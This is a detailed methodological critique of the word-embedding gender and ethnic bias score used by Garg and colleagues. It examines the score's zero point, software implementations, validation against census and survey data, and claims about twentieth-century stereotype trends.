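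Garg and colleagues charted how much each list's vectors vary around their average in each decade, and found little change except for a list of Russian surnames. They concluded that the quality of the group vectors couldn't explain the trends over time. This is a reasonable argument about trends, because a constant offset shifts every decade's score equally. But the position of zero depends on the difference in variance between the two lists within a decade, and even a small difference matters. Their chart shows the variance for each number in the vector, on a scale that ends at 0.0025. In an embedding with 300 numbers per word, a gap of 0.0001 in this variance between the men's and women's lists adds up to 0.03 in squared length, which shifts every score by about 0.014.

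When they fitted a straight line relating occupations' scores to the percentage of women in each job, using all the decade embeddings together, the line predicted a score of −0.038 for a job with equal numbers of men and women. They describe this as an additional bias against women. It may well be, but the score would also be lower if the words in the men's list were slightly more scattered than those in the women's list.

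Another of their results suggests that geometry plays some part. They repeated the analysis with embeddings produced from the same text by a different method, singular value decomposition, and the predicted score for an evenly split job was −0.058. About half of the difference from the first prediction arises because the second method's scores respond more strongly to the percentage of women. The rest is a shift in the position of zero, which can't come from what Americans wrote, since the text is identical.

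### Does rescaling the group vectors help?

An obvious remedy is to scale v1 and v2 to length one as well. Neither the paper nor the code's instructions include this step. The equation uses plain averages, and the instructions cover scaling only for the vectors that users download.

Rescaling makes ‖v1‖² and ‖v2‖² both equal to 1, so that part of the formula disappears, but it also changes the dot products. In the example with average cosines of 0.3, dividing the men's vector by its length raises its dot product with the word to 0.32. The women's vector is shorter, so its dot product rises more, to 0.42. The word still leans towards the scattered list, but only about half as much as before.

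| Version of the score | Result for the example word |
|---|---|
| Distance to plain averages | +0.19 |
| Distance to averages rescaled to length one | +0.10 |
| Difference in average cosine | 0 |

Only the last version gives zero to a word that is equally similar to both groups' words on average. There is still an argument for rescaling. Each word on a scattered list has less of the list's common theme, so an average cosine of 0.3 with that list might reflect a stronger link to the theme than the same average with a tighter list. The versions differ in what counts as "no lean", and a researcher should choose one before looking at the results.

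Another option is to keep the original score and subtract a baseline, such as the average score of several thousand common words. This removes most of an offset that affects all words alike, but it would also remove a real tendency of the whole text to be about men.

### Why the match with cosine doesn't settle it

Garg and colleagues compared their score with a cosine version, x·v2 − x·v1, which is the difference in average cosine. Across eight combinations of embedding, neutral words and groups, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.973, for occupations and White and Asian surnames in the Google News embedding, to 0.999. They concluded that using cosine "makes no difference".

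If cosine and distance scores are highly correlated, either can be used to rank words, but the correlation is unaffected by a constant offset between them. Suppose three words have cosine scores of −0.02, 0 and +0.03, and distance scores 0.05 higher, at +0.03, +0.05 and +0.08. The correlation is exactly 1, but the first word leans towards men by its cosine score and towards women by its distance score.

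The algebra almost guarantees a high correlation. The distance score equals the sum of the offset and twice the cosine score, divided by d1 + d2. If d1 + d2 were the same for every word, the correlation would be 1 whatever the offset. It is lower only because d1 + d2 varies a little between words. Garg and colleagues would have had to report how many words change sign between the two versions to show whether the versions agree about zero.

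### Which readings are safe

The score is safest to use for ranking words from the same list in the same embedding. The offset moves all of them by nearly the same amount, so "nurse" stays above "engineer" whichever version the researcher uses. Words with very similar scores can still swap places. Garg and colleagues warn against relying on the rank of individual words. They mention that "hysterical" is more associated with women than "emotional" is in Google News, although "hysterical" had dropped out of the top 100 in the decade embeddings by 1990.

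Treating zero as neutral is riskier. Garg and colleagues found that words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", moved towards women by 0.005 per decade from 1960 to 1990. They calculated that at this rate the words would be equally associated with men and women a little after 2020. That date depends on where zero is, and an offset of 0.01 would move it by twenty years in either direction without changing the upward trend.

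Positive and negative scores can cancel out in a list's average, as in the worked example, and this can also produce misleading trends. Suppose "nurse" scores +0.10 and "engineer" −0.20 in one decade, for an average of −0.05. If "nurse" then rises to +0.20 while "engineer" stays the same, the average becomes zero. The only change is that "nurse" has become more strongly associated with women, but on a chart it would look as if a bias had ended. Plotting the words individually shows what changed, as does averaging the scores without their signs, which gives 0.15 in the first decade and 0.20 in the second.

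Scores from different embeddings aren't on a common scale. Garg and colleagues scored the same occupations with the same word lists in two other modern embeddings, one trained on Common Crawl (a large collection of web pages) and one on Wikipedia and news agency text. In both, the scores ran from roughly −0.06 to +0.06, less than half as wide as the range in Google News. The same difference in the percentage of women in a job corresponded to a score difference three to five times larger in Google News than in the other two. A score of +0.05 is therefore unremarkable in Google News but near the top of the range in Common Crawl, and we can't conclude from raw scores that news articles are more stereotyped than the web.

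The same applies to decades. If the vectors for men and women move closer together, perhaps because people have begun to write about men and women in more similar ways, then every score tends to shrink. That would be a real change in the text, but it wouldn't show that any particular occupation had changed its associations. Reporting the distance between v1 and v2 for each decade would help to separate the two. (Random error in the averages also inflates distances, as *Measuring distances in high dimensional spaces* explains.)

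### Software

Two free packages compute the score, and their settings can change the result. WEFE (Word Embedding Fairness Evaluation) is a Python library that puts many bias measures into a common form, originally to rank embeddings by bias. It averages each group's vectors, takes the difference between each neutral word's distances to the two averages, and returns the mean of those differences. It also returns each word's score, so users can see whether strong leans in opposite directions have cancelled out. If more than a fifth of the words on any list are missing from the embedding, it returns no score.

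By default, WEFE doesn't scale the vectors to length one, so a user who wants Garg and colleagues' version has to turn scaling on. Without scaling, doubling every number in an embedding doubles every score, and the squared lengths in the formula depend on how long the group words' vectors are as well as how scattered they are. If the men's words have longer vectors, neutral words will tend to be further from v1.

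The cosine option computes cosine similarity, which is higher for closer words, although the documentation calls it cosine distance. A positive result with this option therefore means a closer association with group one, the opposite of what the general instructions state.

An example in the documentation shows how much these choices matter. It scores eight family words against eight words for women and eight for men in a small test embedding. Women are group one in the example, so this report reverses the signs of the distance scores so that positive scores always mean closer to women.

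| Word | Distance, default setting | Distance, vectors scaled to length one | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | +0.106 | +0.046 | +0.105 |
| marriage | +0.102 | +0.043 | +0.100 |
| children | +0.068 | +0.052 | +0.093 |
| parents | −0.001 | +0.022 | +0.051 |
| relatives | −0.048 | −0.005 | +0.016 |
| family | −0.124 | −0.023 | −0.009 |
| cousins | −0.172 | −0.045 | −0.036 |
| home | −0.173 | −0.040 | −0.027 |
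| Average | −0.030 | +0.006 | +0.036 |

With the default setting, words about family lean towards men on average. After scaling they lean very slightly towards women, and with cosine they lean towards women more clearly. The order of the words hardly changes. The last two columns have a correlation of 0.99, but "relatives" is on the men's side in one and the women's side in the other. WEFE's cosine divides by the lengths of the group vectors, so the last column also shows which side each word would be on if the averages were rescaled. "Relatives" probably switches sides because of an offset from the scatter of the lists. None of the three averages reliably shows whether this embedding associates family with women, because they cover only eight words and "wedding" and "home" lean in opposite directions.

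The other package, sweater, is for R. Its source code, *R/rnd.R*, follows the published equation by subtracting each word's distance to the second group from its distance to the first, then adding up the results. Like WEFE's default setting, the function doesn't scale the vectors, so users have to scale them first. Because it adds instead of averaging, its totals can't be compared between word lists of different lengths.

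Chan's manual for the package, *Speedy Word Embedding Association Test and Extras Using R*, says this total "equals to zero when there is no bias". That is true if "no bias" means that every word scores zero, but the total can also be zero when nonzero scores cancel out, as with "nurse" and "engineer". The package can also plot each word's score, which is a better place to start than the total.

Chan's package includes the Google News vectors for Garg and colleagues' 76 occupations and 40 gender words, so anyone can try the calculation without downloading the full embedding. The package's example replaces "femen" with "females". The project's description on Ecosyste.ms refers users to the original Python program for an exact reproduction of the 2018 results.

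## Does the score match census figures and surveys?

Garg and colleagues checked their scores against census figures on who does which job, crowd workers' ratings of jobs, and old surveys of stereotypes. The scores agree with all of these in direction, but the strength of the agreement varies. The outside figures account for about two-thirds of the variation in the scores in the best case and about 6% in the worst.

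### Women's share of each job

For each occupation, Garg and colleagues subtracted the percentage of workers who were men from the percentage who were women. An occupation that is 75% women gets +50, and an evenly split one gets 0. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the embedding score from this difference. The line's r² is the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for, from 0 if it accounts for none to 1 if every occupation lies exactly on the line.

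In the Google News embedding, with 2015 figures for 66 occupations, r² was 0.499. For the 29 professional occupations with census figures, it was 0.595. Taking square roots gives correlations of about 0.71 and 0.77.

Even specialists have confused r² with the correlation. Durrheim and colleagues report the Google News result as a correlation of 0.50, but that figure is r², so the result looks weaker than it is. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, also quote r² values of 0.65 and 0.15 from the 2018 paper's survey comparisons as correlations. The correlations are 0.81 and 0.38.

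A correlation of 0.71 is impressive, given that the news articles span several years and that someone had to match census categories to single words by hand. But Google News gave by far the best fit of the embeddings that Garg and colleagues tried:

| Embedding | r² | Correlation | Predicted score of an evenly split job | Share of women at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.499 | 0.71 | −0.012 | 58% |
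| Common Crawl | 0.149 | 0.39 | 0.000 | 50% |
| Wikipedia and news agencies | 0.105 | 0.32 | +0.010 | 27% |
| Decade embeddings, pooled | 0.236 | 0.49 | −0.038 | never |

(The preprint has even lower values for Common Crawl and Wikipedia, 0.127 and 0.085. Garg and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds that a worker is a woman there, instead of percentages.)

Garg and colleagues present the extra embeddings as further validation and argue that their methods replicate across many embeddings. The direction of the relationship replicates but its strength doesn't, since job shares account for half of the variation in one modern embedding and only 10 to 15% in the other two. A paper that started with the Wikipedia embedding would probably have drawn much more cautious conclusions.

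It's hard to tell what causes the difference, because both the text and the training method changed. The Google News embedding was trained with word2vec and the other two with GloVe. But Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a much closer match with job shares, and they also used a GloVe embedding of web text, with cosine similarity and a different list of occupations. So the weak fit on Common Crawl may have more to do with the word lists than with the web text or GloVe.

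### Does a score mean the same thing in every decade?

For the decade embeddings, Garg and colleagues fitted a separate line to each decade's scores and census figures. The r² ranged from 0.123 for 1990 to 0.287 for 1930, which means correlations between 0.35 and 0.54. The relationship is statistically significant in every decade. The low r² for 1990 is odd because the later decades have more text. When they used singular value decomposition on the same text, r² for 1990 was 0.284, so the training method probably caused the low value.

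They also fitted one line to all nine decades, which gave an r² of 0.236. Letting the line move up or down in each decade raised the r² to 0.298. They took the small improvement as evidence that a given score corresponds to about the same percentage of women in any decade.

The regression tables don't support such a strong claim. In the model with decade terms, a job with the same share of women scores 0.023 higher in 1990 than in 1950. Within a single decade, the share of women would have to rise by nearly 50 percentage points to raise the score that much. This shift barely affects the overall r² because most of the variation is between occupations rather than decades.

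Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They predicted each decade's scores with a line fitted to the other eight decades. For 1910, the squared error was only 2% higher than with a line fitted to that decade alone. For 1990, it was 38% higher, which is a larger error than if they had ignored job shares and given every occupation the average score for 1990.

The scores rose more between 1950 and 1990 than the change in jobs can explain. Writers may have become more willing to associate women with all kinds of work, or the zero point may have drifted. The regressions can't distinguish between these explanations. The pooled model's 638 data points are also weaker evidence than 638 independent ones would be, since they come from about 70 occupations measured up to nine times each.

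### Where is zero?

The intercept of a fitted line is the predicted score when the census number is 0, which means equal numbers of men and women. If a score of zero meant "neutral", the intercept should be close to zero.

In their preprint, Garg and colleagues wrote that evenly split occupations have "no measurable embedding bias" in Google News, and that the lines for the decade embeddings also pass close to the origin. In the published paper, the Google News intercept is slightly below zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.021 to −0.002. The intercepts for the decade embeddings are much further below zero, from −0.028 in 1990 to −0.049 in 1950.

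The change arose mainly because the team reversed the regression. In the preprint they predicted a job's share of women from its score, and in the published paper they predicted the score from the share. The two regressions give the same line only when the correlation is perfect. In the decade embeddings, jobs that score zero are about evenly split between women and men on average, but jobs that are evenly split score well below zero on average. In the preprint, the team tested the first statement but reported the second, so their claim about balanced occupations was never justified.

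In all nine decade embeddings, the published regression lines predict a negative score even for an all-female occupation (−0.024 for 1950). If zero were neutral, this would mean that text from the 1950s typically associated all-female occupations with men.

Differences in the scatter of the group words are a more likely explanation for these intercepts than the additional bias against women that Garg and colleagues see in them. That bias may be partly real, since books from these decades could well discuss men at work more than women at work. But the intercept for Wikipedia is above zero (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.018), which by the same reasoning would mean that Wikipedia has an additional bias towards associating women with jobs. That is hard to believe, because most of its biographies are about men.

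The fitted line is a better reference point than zero. A job well above the line is more strongly associated with women in that embedding than is usual for jobs with the same share of women.

### Ethnic groups

For ethnicity, Garg and colleagues used 2010 census figures for 64 occupations, comparing a minority's workers only with White workers in the same job. With the Google News embedding, the r² was 0.279 for Hispanic Americans (a correlation of 0.53) and 0.065 for Asian Americans (a correlation of 0.25). If there were no relationship, a result at least as strong as the one for Asian Americans would occur by chance about one time in 24.

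The Asian result is weak partly because there was little variation to detect. Even in the jobs with the highest proportion of Asian workers, White workers outnumbered them by about four to one. The surname list probably also weakened the result, because it is mostly Chinese while the census figures cover all Asian Americans.

The zero point is even less meaningful here than it is for gender. The fitted line gives a score of about +0.05 to a job with no Asian workers, so such a job would count as leaning Asian. Garg and colleagues sensibly left these intercepts out of the main text because they are hard to interpret when one group is so much larger than the other. Statements that a particular job "leans Asian" are hard to interpret for the same reason.

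### Stereotypes beyond job shares

Garg and colleagues also tested whether the score reflects what people believe about jobs, since a score that only reproduced census figures would add little to the census. They used ratings from an earlier study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which American crowd workers judged how strongly each occupation is stereotypically associated with men or women. Ratings, census figures and scores were all available for 44 occupations.

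The crowd ratings of jobs accounted for more of the variation in the Google News scores (r² = 0.655) than census job shares did (0.452). Using both in one regression raised r² only slightly, to 0.669, and job shares no longer made a statistically significant contribution.

To examine what the share of women in a job doesn't explain, the researchers used that share to predict each job's embedding score and its crowd rating, then compared the errors of the two predictions (the residuals). Jobs with a more female score than their share of women predicts usually also have a more female rating than it predicts. The published correlation between the two sets of residuals is 0.811.

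This number appears to be wrong. The correlation between the residuals can be calculated from the other published regressions, and it is about 0.63. The preprint, which used log odds, gives 0.65. The correlation between scores and ratings before allowing for job shares is 0.81, so the paper may have reported that by mistake. The conclusion still holds, because 0.63 is a strong correlation for 44 occupations.

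Stereotypes aren't the only possible explanation for why the scores and the ratings depart from the census figures in the same direction. The census category matched to a word may not be quite what people mean by the word, which would produce the same pattern even if everyone had accurate beliefs about who does the job. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that the raters may not have been representative of Americans. Still, this pattern is the best evidence that the score reflects beliefs as well as employment, at least for jobs in recent news text.

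### Surveys of stereotypes

The historical results depend heavily on adjectives, for which there are no census figures. Garg and colleagues therefore used the gender ratings that Williams and Best had collected for 230 of the adjectives. They compared the 1977 ratings with the 1970s embedding and the 1990 ratings with the 1990s embedding.

For stereotypes of Chinese people, Garg and colleagues used three surveys of Princeton students, published in 1933, 1951 and 1969. The students chose traits, such as "industrious", "superstitious" and "sly", that they thought applied to each of ten ethnic groups. The researchers compared the percentage of students who chose each trait for Chinese people with the trait's embedding score for Chinese surnames against White ones. They also tested whether changes in the percentages between 1933 and 1969 matched changes in the embeddings.

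| Comparison | Data points | r² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender ratings of adjectives, 1977 | 230 | 0.062 | 0.25 |
| Gender ratings of adjectives, 1990 | 230 | 0.086 | 0.29 |
| Chinese stereotypes, all three surveys | 35 | 0.146 | 0.38 |
| Chinese stereotypes, change from 1933 to 1969 | 12 | 0.472 | 0.69 |

The paper's main text gives an r² of at least 0.095 for both gender surveys. The 1990 regression reaches 0.095 only when it includes word frequency as a second predictor. For 1977, the regression table gives 0.062 but the caption of the matching chart gives 0.095, which looks like a copying error.

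With 230 adjectives, both relationships are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. People's ratings account for less than 10% of the variation in the adjectives' scores. Garg and colleagues say that the score captures these stereotypes "although noisily", which understates the noise. An average over many adjectives may still be informative, but a list of the ten adjectives most associated with women in a given decade will be very noisy.

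The result for changes in Chinese stereotypes looks much better, and it is the only direct test of whether the embeddings track changing attitudes. But with only 12 trait words, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.90, so the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong. The errors around the fitted line are also very lopsided, which suggests that at least one trait lies far from it. In a sample this small, a single trait can change the correlation considerably.

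The comparison of levels uses 35 data points, but they come from only 15 traits, most of them counted more than once. The score also always compares Chinese people with White Americans, whereas a student who called Chinese people "loyal" in the survey wasn't saying that they were more loyal than White Americans. And students at one elite university are a poor sample of the American public, or of the people who wrote its books.

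### Checks by other researchers

Joseph and Morgan ran a much broader test. They surveyed 247 people about 57 kinds of person, such as "judge", "thug", "toddler" and "nurse". The questions covered 17 dimensions, including how good, powerful, old or female each kind of person typically is and what percentage belong to each ethnic group. Joseph and Morgan added three existing survey datasets, then tried to recover the answers from 12 public embeddings using five published ways of scoring words, including Garg and colleagues' method.

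Across all combinations, the average correlation with the surveys was 0.32. The choice of formula made little difference, and even the most theoretically appealing alternatives were only slightly better than relative norm distance. The topic mattered far more, as embeddings reproduced beliefs about gender fairly well but beliefs about race poorly.

Much of this difference comes from how widely the survey answers varied. The more the answers varied on a dimension, the better the embeddings recovered it (a correlation of 0.91). Answers about gender ranged widely, from those for "mother" to those for "father", while answers about race covered a narrower range. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list of strongly racialized but ungendered words might reverse the ranking. Low variation may also explain the weak fit in the 2018 study, where the Asian share of workers varied little from job to job.

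Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) compared places instead of words. For *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, they trained separate embeddings on English-language tweets from 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, D.C.). They then compared the gender lean of themed word lists with statistics on inequality between men and women. The paper appeared at a workshop in Florence in August 2019, so its evidence is older than its arXiv date of January 2026.

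Their main measure projects each word onto the line between the men's and women's vectors, but they tried relative norm distance on three comparisons across the US regions:

| Word list | Statistic | r², relative norm distance | r², projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat ("dangerous", "toxic") | Women's pay relative to men's | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Crime ("jail", "corrupt") | Women's share of state legislators | 0.39 | 0.49 |
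| Science and technology subjects, and alumni | Women's share of maths and computing degrees | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Women had lower relative pay or fewer seats where words about threat or crime were more strongly associated with women. They earned more of the degrees where the association between women and words about science and technology was stronger.

These figures are almost certainly too high. For each comparison, Friedman and colleagues used a program to pick the words from the list that best fitted the statistic, then measured the fit on the same regions. They also chose the three comparisons after seeing the results of many others. But randomly drawn word lists never got above 0.09 in the main analyses, so the themed lists seem to contain some real information.

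A follow-up, *Gender Gaps Correlate with Gender Bias in Social Media Word Embeddings* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2020), used 143 countries and a different selection of statistics. It found that political words leaned further towards women in countries with more women in parliament (r² = 0.29), and further towards men where more people told the World Values Survey that men make better political leaders. The study used only the projection measure, so it supports the general approach more than the specific score. It also used only English tweets, which in many countries come from an educated minority. The team couldn't say whether the threat words lean towards women because people describe women as threatening or as threatened.

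### How far can you trust one word's score?

If you guessed the average percentage of women for every job on the Google News list, your typical error would be about 24 percentage points. Using each job's score would reduce it to about 17. In the decade embeddings, the score reduces the typical error only from about 28 points to 24, so you can learn very little about the percentage of women in an occupation from its score in a single decade.

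Some individual results are misleading. "Dentist" was among the ten most female occupations in seven of the nine decade embeddings, although nearly all American dentists were men for most of the century, so a result that is consistent across decades isn't necessarily correct. Perhaps dentists mostly appear in books when families and children visit them. "Sailor" was also among the ten in 1940, 1950 and 1970. In Google News, "sailor" and "judge" were among the ten jobs that leaned furthest towards women compared with what their job shares would predict, and it's hard to see a stereotype behind either.

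Joseph and Morgan took pairs of words that the survey clearly separated, such as "boy" and a word for someone whom respondents considered older, and measured how often embeddings put them in the same order. The orders matched for 74.9% of the comparisons in their own data and 82.1% in the older data on the gender of occupations, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are for the best combination of embedding, word list and formula on each dimension, and a researcher without survey data wouldn't know which combination to choose.

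Accuracy was nearly perfect for the words that people rated most extremely, but erratic for those in the middle. For example, the embeddings correctly ranked "thug" and "criminal" by how strongly respondents associated such people with being Black, but not "liberal". An extreme score still isn't necessarily reliable. Joseph and Morgan started from beliefs they knew to be strong and found that the embeddings reproduced them, whereas a historian has only the score and has to infer the belief from it. "Dentist" has an extreme rank in the embeddings even though people don't strongly believe that dentists are women.

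Averaging over a long list is safer because errors that differ from word to word partly cancel out, although an error in the zero point does not. For a claim about a single word, the score is best treated as a reason to read some of the sentences that contain the word.

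## What did it find about stereotypes over the twentieth century?

Garg and colleagues found that in the second half of the century, American text increasingly associated women with work and with words for competence, and the adjectives closest to Asian surnames changed from insults like "barbaric" to words like "passive". They link these changes to the women's movement and to immigration. The long trends are fairly believable, but the evidence for their timing is weaker than it looks, and the evidence for their causes is even weaker.

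### Comparing decades without lining them up

Because the score uses only distances inside one embedding, a researcher can compare the 1920s with the 1980s by comparing two lists of scores.

The simplest way to compare decades is by their average scores, such as the average over all occupations. This comparison can be misleading because the zero point or the scale can drift from one decade to the next.

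Garg and colleagues also used a method that avoids both problems. They scored several hundred adjectives in each decade and calculated the correlation between the scores for every pair of decades, which gives a nine-by-nine matrix. If the adjectives that leaned most towards women in the 1910s still did so in the 1920s, the entry for those two decades is close to 1. Adding a constant to every score, or doubling them all, leaves a correlation unchanged. But a low correlation shows only that the order of the adjectives changed, not whether stereotypes became weaker.

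A sudden change should divide the matrix into blocks, with decades on the same side of the change correlating highly with each other and less with those on the other side. To test for a break between the 1960s and the 1970s, for example, the researchers compared how well each of these decades correlates with the other seven. In the matrix for occupations, the 1910s have a correlation of 0.78 with the 1960s and 0.69 with the 1970s, a difference of 0.09. Each pair of neighbouring decades gives seven such differences. The researchers used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers have different distributions, to compare each pair's seven differences with the 49 from the other pairs.

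The p-values from this test are probably too small. The test assumes independent data, but all seven differences come from the same two embeddings, so one unusual embedding would affect all of them.

### Women, men and work

The average score for occupations is negative in every decade, so the jobs lean towards men. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the score moves steadily towards zero as women's share of these jobs rises. Job shares cannot explain all of the rise in the score, as the comparison with the census showed.

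The trend looks more impressive because it starts in the 1950s, the low point of the century. In the regression with a separate term for each decade, a job with a given share of women scores almost the same in the 1930s as in the 1980s. The data show a fall by the 1950s and then a recovery, with some ups and downs, rather than a century of steady progress.

For adjectives, the matrix has two clear blocks that meet between the 1960s and the 1970s, and the test gives a p-value below 0.0001. Garg and colleagues see this as the effect of the women's movement, which was at its height then. They ran the same test on occupations and got a puzzling result, with by far the lowest p-value between the 1980s and the 1990s. The published correlations explain why:

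| Neighbouring decades | Average difference in correlation, occupations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s and 1920s | 0.049 | 0.30 |
| 1920s and 1930s | 0.043 | 0.20 |
| 1930s and 1940s | 0.034 | 0.62 |
| 1940s and 1950s | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| 1950s and 1960s | 0.034 | 0.71 |
| 1960s and 1970s | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.006 | 0.0002 |

The 1980s and 1990s have almost identical correlations with the other decades. The test flags any unusual set of differences, including unusually small ones, so its most significant "break" in occupations is the most stable period of the century. Interpreting the test therefore requires the size of the change as well as the p-value.

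The largest change for occupations, as for adjectives, falls between the 1960s and the 1970s, though not by a wide margin. But when the researchers used singular value decomposition to produce embeddings from the same text, the largest change for both moved to between the 1970s and the 1980s. They describe the results of the two methods as "qualitatively similar", and both show a large shift in the later part of the century. But because the choice of algorithm can move the largest change by a decade, it can't be dated precisely enough to link it to a particular event.

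### Words for competence and appearance

The matrix doesn't show which way the adjectives moved, so Garg and colleagues also looked at two themed lists. The average score of the 28 competence words rose by 0.005 per decade after 1960 (p = 0.004), but year accounts for only 7% of the variation in the scores. Most of the variation is between words, and a trend this small is hard to see in a scatter plot.

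The 25 words for physical appearance, such as "attractive" and "ugly", also rose slightly, by about 0.002 per decade, but this trend was not significant. The gap between it and the trend for competence words is about 0.003 per decade, roughly as large as its own standard error, so the data don't show that the two trends differ. They therefore don't support the conclusion that women gained a reputation for competence while writers went on describing their looks as before.

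The researchers expected the competence words to reach zero a little after 2020, but their regression table gives a date of about 2031. If the data points are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that date runs from about 2008 to 2143, without allowing for any error in the zero point. This range is so wide that no realistic test could show the prediction to be wrong.

*Bayesian nonparametric temporal dynamic clustering via autoregressive Dirichlet priors* (De Iorio, Favaro and colleagues, 2019) offers a partial check. It used the same score and word lists with COHA embeddings for the 1900s, 1950s and 2000s to demonstrate a statistical method that sorts words into clusters and lets the clusters change over time. The method put 44 of the 76 occupations in a cluster leaning towards men in the 1900s and 36 in the 1950s. By the 2000s all the occupations were in a single cluster, which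 the team classed as neutral. The cluster's average score was still −0.035, but zero was within one standard deviation of it.

This agrees with the earlier finding that occupations moved towards balance. The adjectives give less support to the prediction about competence. "Adaptable", "inventive", "resourceful" and "wise", all on the competence list, leaned towards men in all three decades. Four words out of 28 are too few to be conclusive, and the 2000s are too early to test the prediction, but these words show no sign that the gap closed earlier than predicted.

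The occupation result for "midwife" is also worrying. De Iorio and colleagues found the word strongly associated with men in both the 1900s and the 1950s, which they admit is the opposite of what anyone would expect. In the 2018 study, it was among the ten most female occupations of the 1950s. Both teams got their word lists and COHA embeddings from the same sources, so they must have used different versions of the vectors or handled the word differently.

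### "Hysterical" and "emotional"

The history of single words is where the method is most fun to read about and least reliable. These are the five adjectives that leaned furthest towards women in three of the decades:

| Decade | Most female adjectives, strongest first |
|---|---|
| 1910s | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet |
| 1950s | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid |
| 1990s | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring |

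The early lists read like descriptions of heroines in novels. The 1990s list is harder to interpret. "Artificial" may appear because of artificial insemination, and "physical" because of writing about health or abuse. If so, neither word describes what people thought women were like.

"Hysterical" was once a catch-all diagnosis for mental illness in women and later became a more general word. Garg and colleagues found that it was the fifth most strongly associated with women of all the adjectives in the 1920s, but was no longer in the top hundred by the 1990s. "Emotional" became more associated with women over time and was in the top ten in both the 1980s and the 1990s.

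The story about "hysterical" fits the word's history, but it fits the full tables less well. The word was among the ten most female adjectives only in the 1920s and 1930s, so it dropped out well before the women's movement of the 1960s. And in the Google News embedding, trained on more recent text than any of the decade embeddings, it ranks fourth. Journalists may use the word differently from the writers in COHA, or the scores of single words may just be very noisy.

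### Asian Americans

The researchers repeated the analysis, this time comparing Asian surnames with White ones. They report two breaks in the matrix of adjective scores, one between the 1950s and 1960s (p = 0.011) and one between the 1970s and 1980s (p = 0.0007). They connect the earlier break with the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965, which led to a sharp rise in Asian immigration, and the later one with continued immigration and a second generation growing up.

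The adjectives at the top of the list changed a lot:

| Decade | Most Asian adjectives, strongest first |
|---|---|
| 1910s | irresponsible, envious, barbaric, aggressive, transparent |
| 1950s | disorganized, outrageous, pompous, unstable, effeminate |
| 1990s | inhibited, passive, dissolute, haughty, complacent |

"Monstrous", "hateful" and "cruel" were also in the top ten in the 1910s, and "sensitive" was among them in the 1990s. Garg told Stanford News that "the starkness of the change" stood out. The shift from hostile words to the stereotype of the quiet, passive Asian American matches other scholars' accounts of the period, which gives the result some support.

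But some of the words don't fit this account. The 1990s top ten includes both "passive" and "active", as well as "forceful" and "hearty". "Haughty" was in the top ten in the 1920s, 1940s and 1990s, so it doesn't clearly belong to one era. The two adjectives most associated with Asian surnames in the 1920s were "mellow" and "relaxed", but "hateful" and "cruel" were both in the top ten in the decades before and after. It's unlikely that Americans saw Asian people as mellow for only that decade. With several hundred adjectives and only 20 surnames, some words will reach the top ten by chance.

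The researchers averaged the scores of a whole list of words describing outsiders, such as "devious", "barbaric" and "brutal". The words' average association with Asian surnames declined fairly steadily over the century, except around the Second World War. This is probably the strongest of the ethnic findings, because it covers nine decades and doesn't depend on picking words after seeing the results.

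The wartime exception shows that even this trend is hard to interpret. The surnames are mostly Chinese, and China was an American ally in that war. Reports of Japanese atrocities in China would put words like "brutal" and "cruel" close to Chinese names even if the writers sympathised with the victims. The score is also relative, so the long decline could partly reflect changes in writing about people with names like Harris and Johnson.

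### Russian and Hispanic surnames

For Russian names, Garg and colleagues report a dramatic shift at the start of the Cold War and a minor one around the Russian Revolution. The test supports a break between the 1940s and 1950s (p = 0.001), but not one between the 1910s and 1920s (p = 0.71).

The list of Russian names is also odd. The researchers collected it from various websites, and it includes "Rodin", a French sculptor, and "Babinski", a French neurologist. "Maslow" and "Minsky" are best known as an American psychologist and an American computer scientist, both of whom became prominent around the middle of the century. Writing about psychology could therefore have moved the "Russian" vector in the 1950s even if the Cold War had no effect. This was also the only list whose vectors changed noticeably in how scattered they were over time, which is another reason for caution.

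The researchers describe Hispanic names as "an effective control group" because they show steady change instead of sharp transitions, which fits a history of immigration without a single decisive event. But their table shows a significant break for Hispanic names between the 1920s and 1930s (p = 0.002). This break isn't a case of unusual stability, since the two decades' correlations with other decades differ by about 0.10 on average, more than for any pair of decades in the occupations table above.

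The 1920s embedding probably has poor vectors for these names, which would be enough on its own to create the "break". The 1990s scores have a correlation of 0.49 with those of the 1910s, 0.39 with the 1920s and 0.51 with the 1930s. American authorities did deport or drive out large numbers of people of Mexican descent in the early 1930s, but a lasting change in attitudes wouldn't make the 1910s more similar to the 1990s than the 1920s are.

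### Islam and terrorism in *The New York Times*

For religion, the researchers trained their own GloVe embeddings on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005. Each embedding covers three years. The one labelled 2000, for example, covers 1999 to 2001. They measured whether words about terrorism were closer to words for Islam or to words for Christianity.

The terrorism words were closer to the Islam words than to the Christianity words throughout, and the gap widened after the bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993 and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The size of the gap at any one time is doubtful because the Islam list contains political rulers and the Christianity list doesn't. The increases are more convincing because the lists stayed the same. They also have the most obvious cause of all the historical results, as the newspaper reported at length on attacks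 by people who claimed to act for Islam.

But for the same reason, they are weak evidence of prejudice. "Sheik" is one of the Islam words, and the newspaper's coverage of terrorism in New York in the 1990s often named Sheik Omar Abdel Rahman, who was convicted of plotting attacks there. Accurate court reports would raise the score just as hostile editorials would.

### Did the movements and laws cause the changes?

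The paper is inconsistent about whether it makes causal claims. In the discussion, Garg and colleagues call their historical work exploratory and say they aren't trying to identify causes. Earlier, they write that the women's movement "had a systemic and drastic effect" on how writers portrayed women. Stanford News was more careful and described the changes as correlating with the movement and immigration.

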